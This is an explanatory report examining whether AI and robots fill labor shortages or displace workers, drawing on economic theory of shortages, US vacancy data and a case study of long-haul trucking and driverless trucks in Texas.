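# Does AI fill labor shortages or replace workers? A test of the claim

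## The claim and the economics needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work which otherwise takes human reasoning, from chatbots that draft letters to software that steers robots. The question of whether machines cost people their jobs is older than AI. In the early nineteenth century the mechanized loom put many thousands of hand-weavers out of work, yet economies later created trades that nobody had foreseen. According to *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a survey of opinion for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, six in ten workers in 2018 had an occupation that did not exist in 1940.

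Several heads of technology companies say that AI and robots mostly do work for which employers cannot find people, so their spread eliminates few jobs. Some are referring to jobs that are vacant today, and others to a future shortage of workers as populations age. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, means a shortage that AI itself will cause.

### Three versions of the claim

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, gave the best-known statement about today's unfilled jobs. At the CES technology show in Las Vegas in January 2026, he put the worldwide shortage of workers at tens of millions and called robots "AI immigrants" who would "do the type of work that maybe we decided not to do anymore", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says robots could be 'AI immigrants'*. Malay Mail's *Nvidia CEO praises robots as ‘AI immigrants’* (2026) also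 quotes him as saying, "Having robots will create jobs." He reasoned that robots keep the economy growing and inflation low, and that employers hire more when the economy grows.

Nvidia was still making this case on December 1, 2026, when Rev Lebaredian, one of its vice presidents, told a conference in Washington that robots could make up for missing workers in American industry, with 3.8 million jobs unfilled in manufacturing and 300,000 in construction. Kwon (2026), in *엔비디아 부사장 "美 제조업 부흥, 인간·기계 협업에 달렸다"*, reported the figures without a source. An opinion piece by Pedersen (2026), *The factory floor ran out of people*, expresses the same idea in its headline and adds that "no hiring strategy will fix it". Taken literally, that rules out higher pay too. This argument, that machines can fill jobs for which there are no workers, is the vacancy version of the claim.

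The aging version of the claim is about a future shortage. In July 2026, CBS News' *The U.S. labor market may soon face a new crisis* reported a forecast that baby-boomer retirements and a shrinking younger workforce will cause a severe labor shortage in the United States within a decade. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, builds on forecasts of this kind. The outline of his January 2026 podcast interview, in Lenny's Newsletter's *Marc Andreessen*, describes AI as arriving at the perfect moment to counter "demographic collapse and declining productivity". In the interview itself, Andreessen argued that without AI people would now be panicking about the economy, and that the remaining human workers will be "at a premium, not at a discount". The last claim is a prediction about wages, and it is much bolder than predicting that somebody will have to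 do the work.

Bezos turned the argument round. On June 17, 2026, at the VivaTech conference in Paris, Bezos said that many smart people expect AI to make humans redundant, and disagreed totally: "I think, in fact, AI is going to create a labor shortage." The remark appears in Gioino (2026), in *AI is going to create a labor shortage*, along with an earlier one from May, when Bezos spoke of "labor scarcity" and dismissed fears for radiologists and software engineers. The reason, as Tilo (2026), in *AI adoption will lead to labour shortages, says Bezos*, sets it out, is that AI will let people identify more problems and carry out ideas that used to be too hard to be worth the trouble. People have endless things they want to do, on this view, and once the obstacles fall they will need more hands. This is the new-demand version. Leamer (2026), in *The ‘AI kills jobs’ myth is collapsing*, an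 op-ed, comes close to it, with the argument that AI is driving hiring and that employment has risen alongside automation. (It may have; whether it would have risen faster without the automation is a separate matter.)

People often conflate these versions, but they predict different things. Vacancies should fall as robots spread if Huang is right and rise if Bezos is right, so evidence for one version does not support the other and could well count against it. The aging version depends on neither, and can hold in Japan in 2040 even if Ohio has no labor shortage today. The speakers also have a financial stake in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that robots run on, Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and Bezos co-founded Prometheus, an AI company for engineering and manufacturing that has raised $12 billion. That does not make them wrong, but their claims are forecasts that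 need checking.

### The people who disagree

Some of the sharpest opposition comes from the same industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the losses. Tawil, who collects these statements, also quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who thinks that building AI as capable as people would not be another Industrial Revolution that eventually rewards workers, and might instead mean that "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Senator Bernie Sanders's office warned in a report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. These too are forecasts, and Gioino reports that Amodei and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, have walked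 back their predictions ahead of their companies' stock market listings.

In May 2026, employers in the United States announced 97,006 job cuts and gave AI as a reason for 38,579 of them (40 percent), according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Amazon itself has cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since late 2025, partly because of efficiency gains from AI, according to CP24's *AI will lead to labour shortages, Bezos says in optimistic talk* (2026). Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told staff in 2025 to expect a smaller corporate workforce. These cuts do not refute Bezos, whose claim is about the whole economy in later years. They do show that AI is not only filling jobs that nobody wants, unless employers are using it as an excuse for cuts they would have made anyway. Tilo notes that some experts suspect they are.

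The economist Dean Baker is skeptical of both camps. In *It's Running Out of Workers Day at the Washington Post!* (2026), he sees almost no evidence so far that AI has affected employment, and complains that newspapers warn of running out of jobs and of running out of workers without noticing that the two are opposites. Baker has a point about the economy as a whole at one moment, but some occupations can have too few workers while others have too many, because workers are not interchangeable. The columnist Allison Schrager expects that the United States may end up with many unemployable graduates and a massive labor shortage at the same time, because schools and the immigration system do not produce enough of the people employers need. A surplus of junior analysts, for example, would not quickly relieve a nursing home's shortage of aides. The claim therefore has to be tested trade by trade,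 and a finding about truck driving will not apply to call centers.

### Supply, demand and tasks

Labor demand is the number of workers employers want at each wage, and it usually falls as the wage rises. Labor supply is the number of people willing to do the work at each wage, and it usually rises with the wage. At some wage the two numbers match. A labor shortage occurs when employers want to hire more workers at the going wage than are willing to work at it. Strictly speaking, Bezos predicts a rise in labor demand, which becomes a shortage only where wages do not rise fast enough for supply to match demand.

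A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine usually takes over only some of them. That is why Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, can argue that AI is poised to take over many tasks but perhaps not the jobs they belong to. Economists call a machine a substitute for a kind of worker if its use lowers demand for that worker, and a complement if its use raises demand. Because the labels describe the effect on demand rather than the machine's design, the same program can be a substitute for one occupation and a complement for another.

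Whether AI fills labor shortages or replaces workers depends on two effects. The displacement effect is the fall in labor demand when machines take over people's tasks. The productivity effect is the rise in labor demand when cheaper production expands output.

An accounting example with invented numbers shows both. Suppose a budget forecast for a small business takes ten hours, eight of arithmetic and copying and two of judgment and talking with the client. At $50 an hour, it costs $500. A firm that sells 100 forecasts a month needs 1,000 hours of work, or about six accountants. Then the firm buys spreadsheet software that cuts the eight hours to two, so a forecast takes four hours and costs $200. If clients still order 100 a month, only displacement occurs, and the firm needs 400 hours of work, or two or three accountants. But at $200, some clients want a forecast every quarter, and businesses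 that never bought one start to. At 250 forecasts a month, the firm needs 1,000 hours again. At 400, it needs 1,600 hours and ten accountants, more than before, even though the software does most of the work that used to fill their day.

Total hours of work equal hours per forecast times the number of forecasts, so hiring rises only if sales grow by a larger factor than the hours per forecast shrink. Economists state this condition using the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. If labor is the only cost and the customer gets the whole saving, employment grows when the elasticity is above one and shrinks when it is below. If labor is only half of the cost, the same saving in hours lowers the price by about half as much, so the elasticity has to be around two. It has to be higher still if the firm keeps part of the saving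 as profit.

Something like the happy case seems to have happened with real spreadsheets. Fortune (2026) quotes an estimate by David George of Andreessen Horowitz that the United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not prove it, because finance grew over those decades for many reasons besides easier arithmetic. The losses and gains were also in different occupations, so the figures do not show how many bookkeepers became analysts.

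Higher productivity can also reduce employment. In Tawil's example, a shop replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to watch over them. Productivity goes up, but customers don't buy four times as many groceries, so three jobs are lost. The same thing happened in farming on a huge scale in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when harvests per worker grew far faster than the demand for food. Andreessen has written that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". That is at least arguable for whole economies over long periods, but it is false for single trades such as hand-weaving.

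People disagree about which case fits the office work AI is now reaching. The economist David Autor thinks demand for healthcare, education and computer code is almost limitless. Tawil doubts that companies would become twice as litigious if legal services cost half as much. If labor is the main cost of legal services, demand would have to about double at that price just to keep the same number of lawyers busy.

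The productivity effect also adds jobs in other trades. Customers who pay less for forecasts have money left for restaurants or home repairs, and those businesses hire. Firms can also use new tools to make new products. Tawil cites research on Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 and increased employment by 23 percent, largely because they used the machines to make new things and reach new customers. However, a firm that automates may grow partly at the expense of rivals that do not, so its growth doesn't necessarily raise employment in the country as a whole.

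Having more jobs doesn't necessarily make workers better off, so the test also needs the labor share, which is the part of the value produced that goes to workers as pay. If a workshop produces $100,000 of value and pays $60,000 in wages, its labor share is 60 percent. If a machine then raises the value to $150,000 and total wages to $75,000, the workers as a group earn more, but their share falls to 50 percent and the owners get most of the gain.

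### Four questions

A shortage figure such as Lebaredian's 3.8 million means little unless we know who counted the jobs, over what period, and at what wage they were open. An employer who finds nobody at $17 an hour may find plenty of people at $23. Whether the shortage is real matters most for the vacancy version of the claim.

The claim that AI fills labor shortages depends partly on whether employers would otherwise have hired people. Without AI, an employer with a vacancy might have raised pay, trained beginners or recruited abroad. In that case, AI took a job that someone would have had, even though it displaced no current employee. Layoff counts don't include these lost jobs. The Challenger figures, for example, record job cuts that employers announce, and employers don't announce the hiring they would have done without AI.

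Andreessen's "premium" for the remaining workers depends on the productivity effect and on whether those workers can claim part of the proceeds. Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Economic Policy Institute, 2024) that policy choices that tilted power toward employers have held down most workers' pay, and that technology had little to do with it. If they are right, AI could relieve a shortage without raising the wages of the remaining workers, and could even lower them, since the shortage gave those workers some leverage.

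A full test of the claim also covers what happens after the shortage ends. Shortages caused by a boom can vanish within a year, whereas those caused by a falling population may persist for decades, so the claim is easier to defend when the shortage comes from an aging population. But the machines remain after either kind of shortage ends. A warehouse that bought robots because nobody applied will still have them when a recession brings the applicants back.

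## What a labor shortage is

Employers complain of a labor shortage when jobs stay empty for a long time. Economists have no official definition, but they generally mean that employers want to hire more workers than are available at the going wage. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) adds that the gap has to last. In a textbook market, the gap soon closes because employers who cannot find staff raise wages, which attracts more applicants and leads some employers to hire fewer people. A lasting shortage therefore needs an explanation.

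An invented town shows how much the explanation for vacancies matters. To attract L workers of some kind, the town's employers have to pay an hourly wage of w = 20 + 0.25L, so 60 people will work for $35 and 80 people for $40. The last worker hired adds 80 − 0.5L dollars an hour to what the employers produce, so each additional worker adds slightly less than the one before. If many employers compete for staff, they keep hiring until the wage equals what the last worker adds. Setting 20 + 0.25L equal to 80 − 0.5L gives 80 workers at a market-clearing wage of $40, with no vacancies. At $35, employers would want 90 people and only 60 would come, which leaves 30 vacancies. Those 30 vacancies can have very different causes.

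### Pay that somebody holds down

Suppose the town's employers are schools or nursing homes, and a public budget lets them pay no more than $35. They hire 60 people and keep looking for 30 more. Folk (1968), in *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*, calls this a controlled-price shortage. Folk's example is the American high school after the Korean War, when industry was bidding up the pay of people with mathematical training. Schools paid all teachers on one scale and could not offer mathematics teachers more, so unqualified teachers taught a substantial part of the mathematics classes. Home care is a more recent case. In earlier research, Barnow and colleagues found that agencies often had trouble recruiting because of the government's rules on what it reimburses for patients on Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs. This happened even though the training is short,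 which should allow a quick supply of new workers.

If the town lifted its cap, pay would rise to $40 and all 30 vacancies would disappear. Workers would fill 20 of them, and employers would withdraw the other 10 because they would not hire for them at $40. So even when a shortage is real, the number of vacancies overstates how many people are missing.

### Pay that rises too slowly

In the 1950s American employers and officials complained of a shortage of engineers and scientists. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a study of whether such a shortage existed and in what sense one could, *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers* (Alchian, Arrow and Capron, 1958). *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959) gave the explanation that became well known. Employers raise pay in response to vacancies, but with a delay, and if demand keeps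 growing, pay never catches up.

Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, modeled a market in which pay rises at a speed proportional to the shortage. In the town, each extra dollar of pay closes the gap by six workers, because four more people apply and employers want two fewer. If demand grows by 18 workers a year at any given wage, the market-clearing wage therefore climbs by $3 a year. If employers raise pay by 10 cents a year for every vacancy in town, 30 vacancies also raise pay by $3 a year. Pay then stays $5 below the market-clearing wage, and the 30 vacancies remain. If employers reacted twice as strongly, the number of vacancies would settle at 15, but pay would still rise by $3 a year. Arrow proves that, across many connected occupations, the long-run growth of pay depends only on supply and demand, while the speed of reaction determines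 how large the shortage is.

Once demand stops growing, this kind of shortage goes away on its own. In the example, half of the vacancies would disappear in a little over a year. The United States seems to have had a similar shortage of pharmacists. Industry representatives told Barnow and colleagues that pharmacists had been scarce when grocery stores opened pharmacy counters and pharmacies extended their hours. Pay then rose, and demand fell back.

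Employers have ordinary reasons to be slow to raise pay. Folk points out that salary surveys give only broad ranges, so nobody is sure what to offer, and that many companies cap salaries. A company can also pay well below the going rate for years and still keep much of its experienced staff.

### An employer that chooses its own wage

Economists call an employer's power to set wages monopsony. A firm can have this power without being the only employer in town. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) defines it by what happens when one firm changes its pay. Under perfect competition, a firm that cut wages slightly would lose all its workers. A firm with monopsony power would lose only some of them, because the rest find other jobs less suitable or do not know about them.

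Now suppose a single employer does all the hiring in the town and pays everyone the same wage. It has 60 workers at $35 an hour. To hire one more, it has to offer $35.25 and raise the other 60 to that wage, which costs another $15 an hour. The new worker would cost $50.25 an hour and add $49.50, so the employer stops at 60. In general, one more worker costs 20 + 0.5L, which equals the worker's value of 80 − 0.5L when L is 60.

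At $35 an hour, this firm would employ 90 people, but it has 30 vacancies that it would profit from filling and cannot fill. Raising pay to $40 and employing 80 people would reduce its surplus (the value its workers add, less their wages) from $1,800 an hour to $1,600. The wage therefore has no tendency to rise, even though no budget or delay holds it down. This fits the wording of the definition of a shortage, since the firm wants more workers at the going wage than will come, but the firm set that wage itself.

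Scott Sumner, writing for Econlib (2016), argued that economists should not scold such employers for misusing the word "shortage." In his view, the situation is not literally a shortage but feels very much like one to the employer. Firms may not want to pay newcomers more than existing staff because morale might suffer, union rules might forbid it, or existing staff could leave for other firms that also pay newcomers more. A signing bonus is one way around the problem, so a firm that advertises bonuses but not higher wages may be protecting its existing pay scale.

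In the example, a wage rise of 1 percent brings in about 2.3 percent more workers. Caldwell and colleagues report that most estimates for real firms lie between 1 and 4 percent, with a median of about 2, so the invented employer is fairly typical. They caution that a firm with the power to underpay may not use it fully, for example because of a minimum wage or because workers who feel cheated will put in less effort. *Monopsony as a metaphor for the emerging post union labour market* (2007) argues that when unions weaken, the main result is lower wages and widespread complaints of labor shortages, with little gain in employment.

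### A projection of need

Some reported shortages are only projections. In the early 1960s the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected a shortage of 267,000 engineers by 1970. It multiplied forecasts of total employment in each industry by the expected share of engineers, then compared the result with the number of engineers it expected to be available. The bureau acknowledged that its projections showed "the Nation's needs in 1970, rather than actual employment".

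Such a calculation leaves out pay. Folk thought it very unlikely that so many vacancies would ever accumulate, since even a few would lead employers to bid harder for engineers. The result also depends on what people think the country needs. The National Planning Association put the coming deficit of scientists and engineers at 147,700 if the aim was to maintain growth, and at 378,000 if it was to achieve national goals.

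Health planners work in a similar way. Lane's *Shortage or surplus* contrasts the economist's definition of a shortage with those that medical professionals use, which start from patients' needs or from ratios. Estimates made this way can still be useful, since a country may sensibly want more nurses than its hospitals are willing to pay for. Arrow and Capron called this a "social demand shortage". It is a judgment about what society ought to buy, and it does not imply that any employer has a vacancy today.

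### How to tell them apart

The classic test for a shortage is whether pay rises relative to other occupations. Blank and Stigler (1957), in *The Demand and Supply of Scientific Personnel*, reasoned that if demand outgrows supply at recent salaries, employers will bid those salaries up. They found that engineers' relative pay had declined over the first half of the twentieth century. The decline reversed slightly after 1950, but they dismissed this as a "minor cross current in the tide" and concluded that there had been no shortage up to at least 1955.

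Arrow and Capron objected that nobody had complained of a shortage before the Korean War, so the cross current was what needed explaining. Using later data, Folk found that engineers' pay rose from 1953 into the 1960s relative to the pay of all wage and salary workers, but did not clearly rise relative to pay in other professions. The test's result therefore depends on the comparison group, and if the other professions are also short of people, the test will miss the shortage in all of them.

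A more serious weakness is that rising pay signals only one kind of shortage. When a budget caps pay or an employer chooses to keep it low, pay can stay flat while vacancies go unfilled for years. Pay can also rise without a shortage if employers promptly match the market-clearing wage as it climbs. One therefore has to look at several signs together. From this reasoning, one would expect roughly the following.

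| Why posts are empty | Relative pay | How long posts stay open | Turnover | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A budget or rule holds pay down | Flat or falling | Long, mainly at the employers under the rule | Staff leave for employers that can pay more | Overtime, as far as the budget allows |
| Pay rises too slowly | Rising | Longer while demand grows, then shorter | Quits rise as people move to firms that raised pay sooner | Overtime rises, then falls back |
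| The employer chooses a low wage | Flat, unless demand grows | Some posts always open, more in good years | Most staff stay when pay slips a little behind other firms | Overtime only where it costs less than raising everyone's pay |
| The shortage is a projection | No change yet | No change yet | No change yet | No change yet |

Turnover alone can produce vacancies. If a firm with 100 jobs loses half its staff every year and takes a month to replace each person, about four jobs are empty at any moment, even though the firm eventually fills every one. Long-distance trucking has high turnover, and economists disagree about whether it has a labor shortage.

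Hours worked are better evidence of how badly an employer needs the work than of why its posts are empty. In the town above, an hour of overtime at time and a half would cost $52.50 and add about $50, so an employer would not order any even with 30 vacancies. Barnow and colleagues expect employers in a real shortage to take at least some costly steps, such as paying overtime, training beginners, improving conditions or raising pay. They also list buying machinery, as one of the slower responses. They decided against a single numerical measure because they saw no simple way to combine the signs. Britain's Migration Advisory Committee, which advises on the occupations that warrant admitting foreign workers, uses 14 numerical indicators.

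### When higher pay is not enough

Paying more, the usual advice to employers who complain of a shortage, doesn't always add workers quickly. Training a physician takes many years, so higher wages this spring can't produce new physicians by the fall. If the supply of workers in the example were stuck at 60, pay would have to rise from $35 to $50 to eliminate the vacancies. There would still be only 60 workers, and the employers who valued them least would have stopped trying to hire.

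Folk found that higher salaries for engineers led many employers to do without them but did not bring more students into the field. In 1964, engineering freshmen made up 10.4 percent of men entering college, a lower share than before, though mathematics and physics attracted a slightly larger share of students.

Public budgets are a different limit. The director of a publicly funded nursing home who cannot raise wages has a real shortage. Whoever sets the budget could end or at least reduce the shortage, but has chosen to spend the money on something else.

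A shrinking working-age population affects the whole economy. In Arrow's model, losing 18 workers a year has the same effect as needing 18 more, so vacancies can last as long as the decline does. One trade can fill its vacancies by raising pay and drawing workers from another, but that moves the shortage to the other trade. The whole country can draw only on immigrants and people who are not working, such as early retirees. Fewer workers do not necessarily mean a shortage in the economist's sense, because if wages rise enough, employers will give up the least valuable jobs and the vacancies will close. Andreessen's prediction that the remaining workers will be "at a premium" depends on wages rising in this way.

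The claim that machines do work for which nobody is available is strongest when the shortage comes from training delays or a shrinking population, because higher pay would not quickly have produced the missing workers. It is weaker when an employer has chosen a low wage, since in the example another $5 an hour would have brought in 20 people.

### Vacancies in the United States

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has counted job vacancies in the United States every month since December 2000, in a survey of about 21,000 workplaces. It counts a job as open if work could start within 30 days and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. The vacancy rate is the number of open jobs divided by the sum of open and filled jobs. Before 2018 it moved between 2 and 4 percent. It rose from 4.5 percent in December 2020 to a record 7.4 percent in March 2022, then fell to 5.3 percent by January 2024.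 For most months between December 2021 and April 2023, there was one unemployed person for every two open jobs, compared with an average of about two unemployed people per open job since 2000.

The jump looks like slow adjustment. Consumer demand surged after the pandemic shutdowns while many people stayed out of work, and employers could not raise pay or find staff fast enough. The steady fall began in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, but the timing is surely a coincidence, since hardly any employer could have filled jobs with it so soon. Falling vacancies are therefore weak evidence that machines have filled a shortage. The 2 to 4 percent of jobs that remained open even in recessions is harder to interpret. Part of it is ordinary turnover, and part may come from employers that choose low wages. The survey does not record occupations, so it cannot show which workers, such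 as nurses or welders, are missing.

Lebaredian's figure of 3.8 million unfilled manufacturing jobs looks like a projection of how many people manufacturers will have to hire over several years. It can hardly be a count of current vacancies, because American manufacturers employ a little under 13 million people, and 3.8 million vacancies would mean a vacancy rate of about 23 percent, three times the record for the whole economy.

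Manufacturers' complaints of labor shortages have gone beyond the evidence before. In 2011 a manufacturing trade association reported that 74 percent of firms saw a lack of skilled production workers as a significant obstacle to expanding or becoming more productive. When Paul Osterman and Andrew Weaver surveyed manufacturers in 2012 and 2013, only 16.1 percent agreed that lack of access to skilled workers was a major obstacle to financial success. The questions differed, which may explain some of the gap. But pay for production workers had not risen, even for the most highly trained, so a shortage of the Arrow and Capron kind is unlikely. Some firms may still have been unable to fill jobs at the wage they had chosen.

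## Truck driving: a disputed shortage and driverless trucks

American trucking companies have complained of a driver shortage since the mid-1980s, a few years after Congress deregulated their industry. Since 2025, driverless trucks have hauled freight commercially in Texas. Trucking is therefore a good test of the vacancy version of the claim. Nearly two million employees drive heavy trucks in the United States. The complaint mostly concerns the roughly one-fifth who work for long-distance truckload carriers, which haul full trailers for other businesses on routes that change with each load.

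### The industry's estimate

The best-known shortage figures come from the American Trucking Associations (ATA), the main trade association of trucking companies. Cullen (2021), in *ATA*, reported the association's estimate that the shortage would reach a record of just over 80,000 drivers that year and could grow to 160,000 in less than ten years. According to Matrack (2026), the latest figure on ATA's website in July 2026 was 78,800, and the site had no estimate for that year.

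These figures are the gap between projected demand for drivers and projected supply, not counts of trucks without drivers. ATA does not publish its full method, but Burks, Kildegaard and colleagues (2023) reconstructed it in *When Is High Turnover Cheaper?*, mainly from a report that ATA commissioned from consultants in 2005. The consultants forecast how many drivers the industry would need as the economy grew. To forecast supply, they extended the recent trend in the share of each demographic group that drives trucks and applied the result to the group's expected size. Projected supply lags behind projected demand because carriers have traditionally recruited young white men from blue-collar backgrounds, whose number is falling.

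Like the engineer projections of the 1960s, the calculation leaves out how people respond to pay. The consultants knew this and projected a gap of 111,000 drivers in 2014 "in the absence of substantial market adjustments". They wrote that drivers' pay had to rise relative to pay in home building. Carriers did complain of a shortage in 2014. Pay then rose, new kinds of recruits came in, and by 2016 the freight market was sluggish and fewer drivers were changing jobs. Burks and colleagues caution that it is impossible to tell from public data how much of the gap closed because drivers arrived and how much because freight demand fell.

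The current figure is also hard to reconcile with the size of the workforce. ATA says the shortage is mostly confined to long-distance truckload carriers, which employ about 400,000 drivers. If those carriers were short 78,800 drivers, about one in six of their driving jobs would be vacant, more than twice the record vacancy rate for the whole economy.

### The case against a lasting shortage

*Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?* (Burks and Monaco, 2018) uses government surveys from 2003 to 2017 to check whether the market for truck drivers behaves like other blue-collar labor markets. A version appeared in the Labor Department's Monthly Labor Review in March 2019. Some of the findings support ATA. Drivers' pay was strong compared with similar occupations, and their unemployment rate was persistently lower, which Burks and Monaco call a tight labor market. But they also found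 that people took up driving when it paid better than their alternatives and left when it paid worse. Nothing seemed to keep workers out, so higher pay should bring in more of them, given time.

Bob Costello, chief economist of the American Trucking Associations (ATA), replied in *ATA Statement on Flaws in Bureau of Labor Statistics’ Driver Shortage Article* (2019). He objected that the data could not separate long-distance truckload drivers from other drivers, and that other blue-collar workers, unlike long-distance drivers, sleep at home. He said carriers had enough applicants but too few who met the requirements on age, licensing, drug tests and driving record, and that some had to reject 90 percent of applicants. He added that if wages were rising because carriers could not find qualified drivers, that was itself evidence of a shortage.

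The objection about the data was fair, and later work looked at truckload carriers directly. In the National Academies' *Driver Retention and Turnover in Long-Distance Trucking* (2024), part of a study ordered by Congress, a committee reviewed the evidence and called claims of a long-term shortage "spurious". Most courses for the required license take six or seven weeks, so higher pay should bring in new drivers within months. A lasting shortage should also have raised truckers' relative pay, but average hourly earnings at long-distance truckload carriers stayed below those in residential construction from 2006 to 2024, although the gap nearly closed after the housing crash. Drivers may still earn more per year than construction workers because they work longer hours. A chronic lack of drivers would also have kept freight prices high, but they rose and fell in cycles.

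Costello's point about qualifications is harder to dismiss, since a pay raise can't give an applicant a clean driving record. But the 90 percent rejection rate is a share of applications, and one unsuitable applicant can apply to ten carriers. Other companies that run heavy trucks long distances hire under the same federal license and drug-testing rules and keep their drivers. ATA has since moved toward the qualifications argument. At its October 2025 conference, Costello said the country had "a quality problem around drivers, much more so than an absolute number", according to Overdrive's *DOT's Duffy killed the 'driver shortage' narrative* (2025).

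The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents drivers who own their trucks and small trucking companies, has long denied that there is a shortage. According to Lockridge (2019), in *Labor Department Analysis Questions Driver Shortage*, OOIDA sees the problem as low pay and widespread poor treatment. OOIDA's *The Churn* (2025) traces the problem to deregulation, when thousands of non-union carriers entered the business, unions lost influence, and drivers' pay stagnated or fell after inflation. OOIDA also has an interest in this dispute, because its members compete with any new drivers that talk of a shortage helps to attract, while ATA's members would benefit from hiring them.

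### Why truckload drivers quit

ATA has surveyed carriers for decades on driver turnover, the number of drivers who leave in a year as a percentage of those employed. From 1996 to early 2023, turnover averaged 92.7 percent at large truckload carriers and 77.6 percent at small ones. It averaged 11.8 percent among long-distance drivers at less-than-truckload carriers, which combine small shipments at their own terminals. A separate survey found an average of 15 percent at companies that haul their own goods. ATA does not reveal how many carriers respond, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but sampling error is unlikely to explain differences this large. Even in the depths of the Great Recession, when other blue-collar jobs were scarce, turnover at large truckload carriers was 39 percent.

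Less-than-truckload drivers usually run between the same terminals, so they know when they will be home, while truckload drivers go wherever the next load is. Truckload drivers also earn less, and because carriers pay by the mile, their income changes from week to week. Many truckload drivers who quit stay in the trade. In interviews conducted for the National Academies committee, almost two-thirds of long-distance drivers planned to remain in long-haul trucking, but only about half planned to stay with their current carrier.

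Burks and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain why most carriers do not offer better schedules and higher pay. In the model, drivers prefer a certain number of loads per month, and they want more loads when each one pays more. The share of drivers who quit grows with the square of the difference between the loads they get and the loads they want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers want ten loads a month and 1 percent of them quit each month if they get eleven. Then 4 percent quit each month at twelve loads and 9 percent at thirteen, and a monthly rate of 9 percent adds up to more than 100 percent a year. The first extra load gets a tenth more work out of every truck and causes very few drivers to quit. A carrier that wants the lowest total cost will therefore always push its drivers somewhat past what they prefer and replace those who leave.

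The cheapest quit rate in the model is

q = K / [(2bT − 1) × n × T]

where K is the cost of a truck, T is the cost of training a new driver, b measures how sensitive drivers are to a bad workload, and n is the number of drivers per truck. Turnover is zero only if trucks are free or training is infinitely expensive. The model is highly simplified, but it explains how carriers can always be looking for drivers even when a higher wage would bring them in.

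In 1997 J.B. Hunt, a large carrier, raised its pay per mile by 35 percent and stopped hiring beginners. Its turnover and crash rates both fell by about half, but by 2002 it had cut starting pay back to near the old level. The reversal suggests that the savings did not cover the cost of the raise, although Hunt was also moving its business toward rail. Labor makes up about 40 percent of a typical carrier's costs, so a 35 percent raise adds roughly 14 percent to total costs. Truckload carriers aim for margins of 8 to 12 percent, and shippers can easily move their freight to a cheaper rival. If every carrier raised pay at once, shippers would have to cover more of the cost, but no carrier can make the others follow.

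Unpaid waiting makes the job worse. Drivers paid by the mile are usually paid for a standard distance per trip, so they may earn little or nothing for hours spent waiting at a warehouse dock. A driver who earns 60 cents a mile and averages 50 miles an hour makes $300 in ten hours of driving, or $30 an hour. If three of those ten hours go to waiting, the driver makes $210, or $21 an hour, at the same advertised rate per mile. Federal overtime law also does not cover interstate truck drivers.

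Waiting also uses up working time, which federal rules limit to about 60 hours in seven days. If 400,000 drivers who normally drive 35 hours a week each spent two of their weekly waiting hours driving instead, they would haul as much extra freight as about 23,000 additional drivers. But warehouses and carriers have little reason to shorten the delay as long as the driver bears most of its cost.

### Where driverless trucks run

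Aurora Innovation, the leading American developer of driverless trucks, opened its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston, in spring 2025 and added a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso that fall. At that point five driverless trucks were regularly carrying customers' freight, according to Trucking Dive (2025). In February 2026 Aurora (2026) reported 250,000 driverless miles and a network of 10 routes. The expansion followed tests between Fort Worth and Phoenix, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026). Aurora kept a human observer in the cab on some trips but planned to run its next generation of trucks without one.

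Those trucks went into service in July 2026. Aurora's manufacturing partner, Roush, aimed to build them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Aurora expected to have a couple hundred on the road by then. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that the carrier Hirschbach Motor Lines has agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system. Among Aurora's competitors, Volvo and its partners had launched a service in Texas and the developer Kodiak was prioritizing highway driving, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (October 2026).

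These fleets are still tiny, so any effect on jobs lies almost entirely in the future. By June 2026 Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 miles without a driver, about what four or five long-haul drivers cover in a year. If 200 trucks run day and night and each does the work of two and a half drivers, they replace the labor of 500 people, about one in 800 long-distance truckload drivers.

The developers present driverless trucks as relief for a driver shortage. Aurora told shareholders that the El Paso route is hard to staff and hard for one driver to complete in a day. Torc, another developer, lists ATA's 2019 and 2021 shortage reports among the sources for its leaflet *Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025). Torc expects drivers to work closer to home and expects new jobs for technicians, inspectors and remote assistants.

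Aurora's description of El Paso combines two advantages of driverless trucks. They could fill vacancies, which a route that drivers avoid may well have. They also do not need to stop for the night, so they deliver sooner and spread their purchase price over more miles, which would make them attractive even to a carrier with plenty of drivers.

### How much work the trucks could take over

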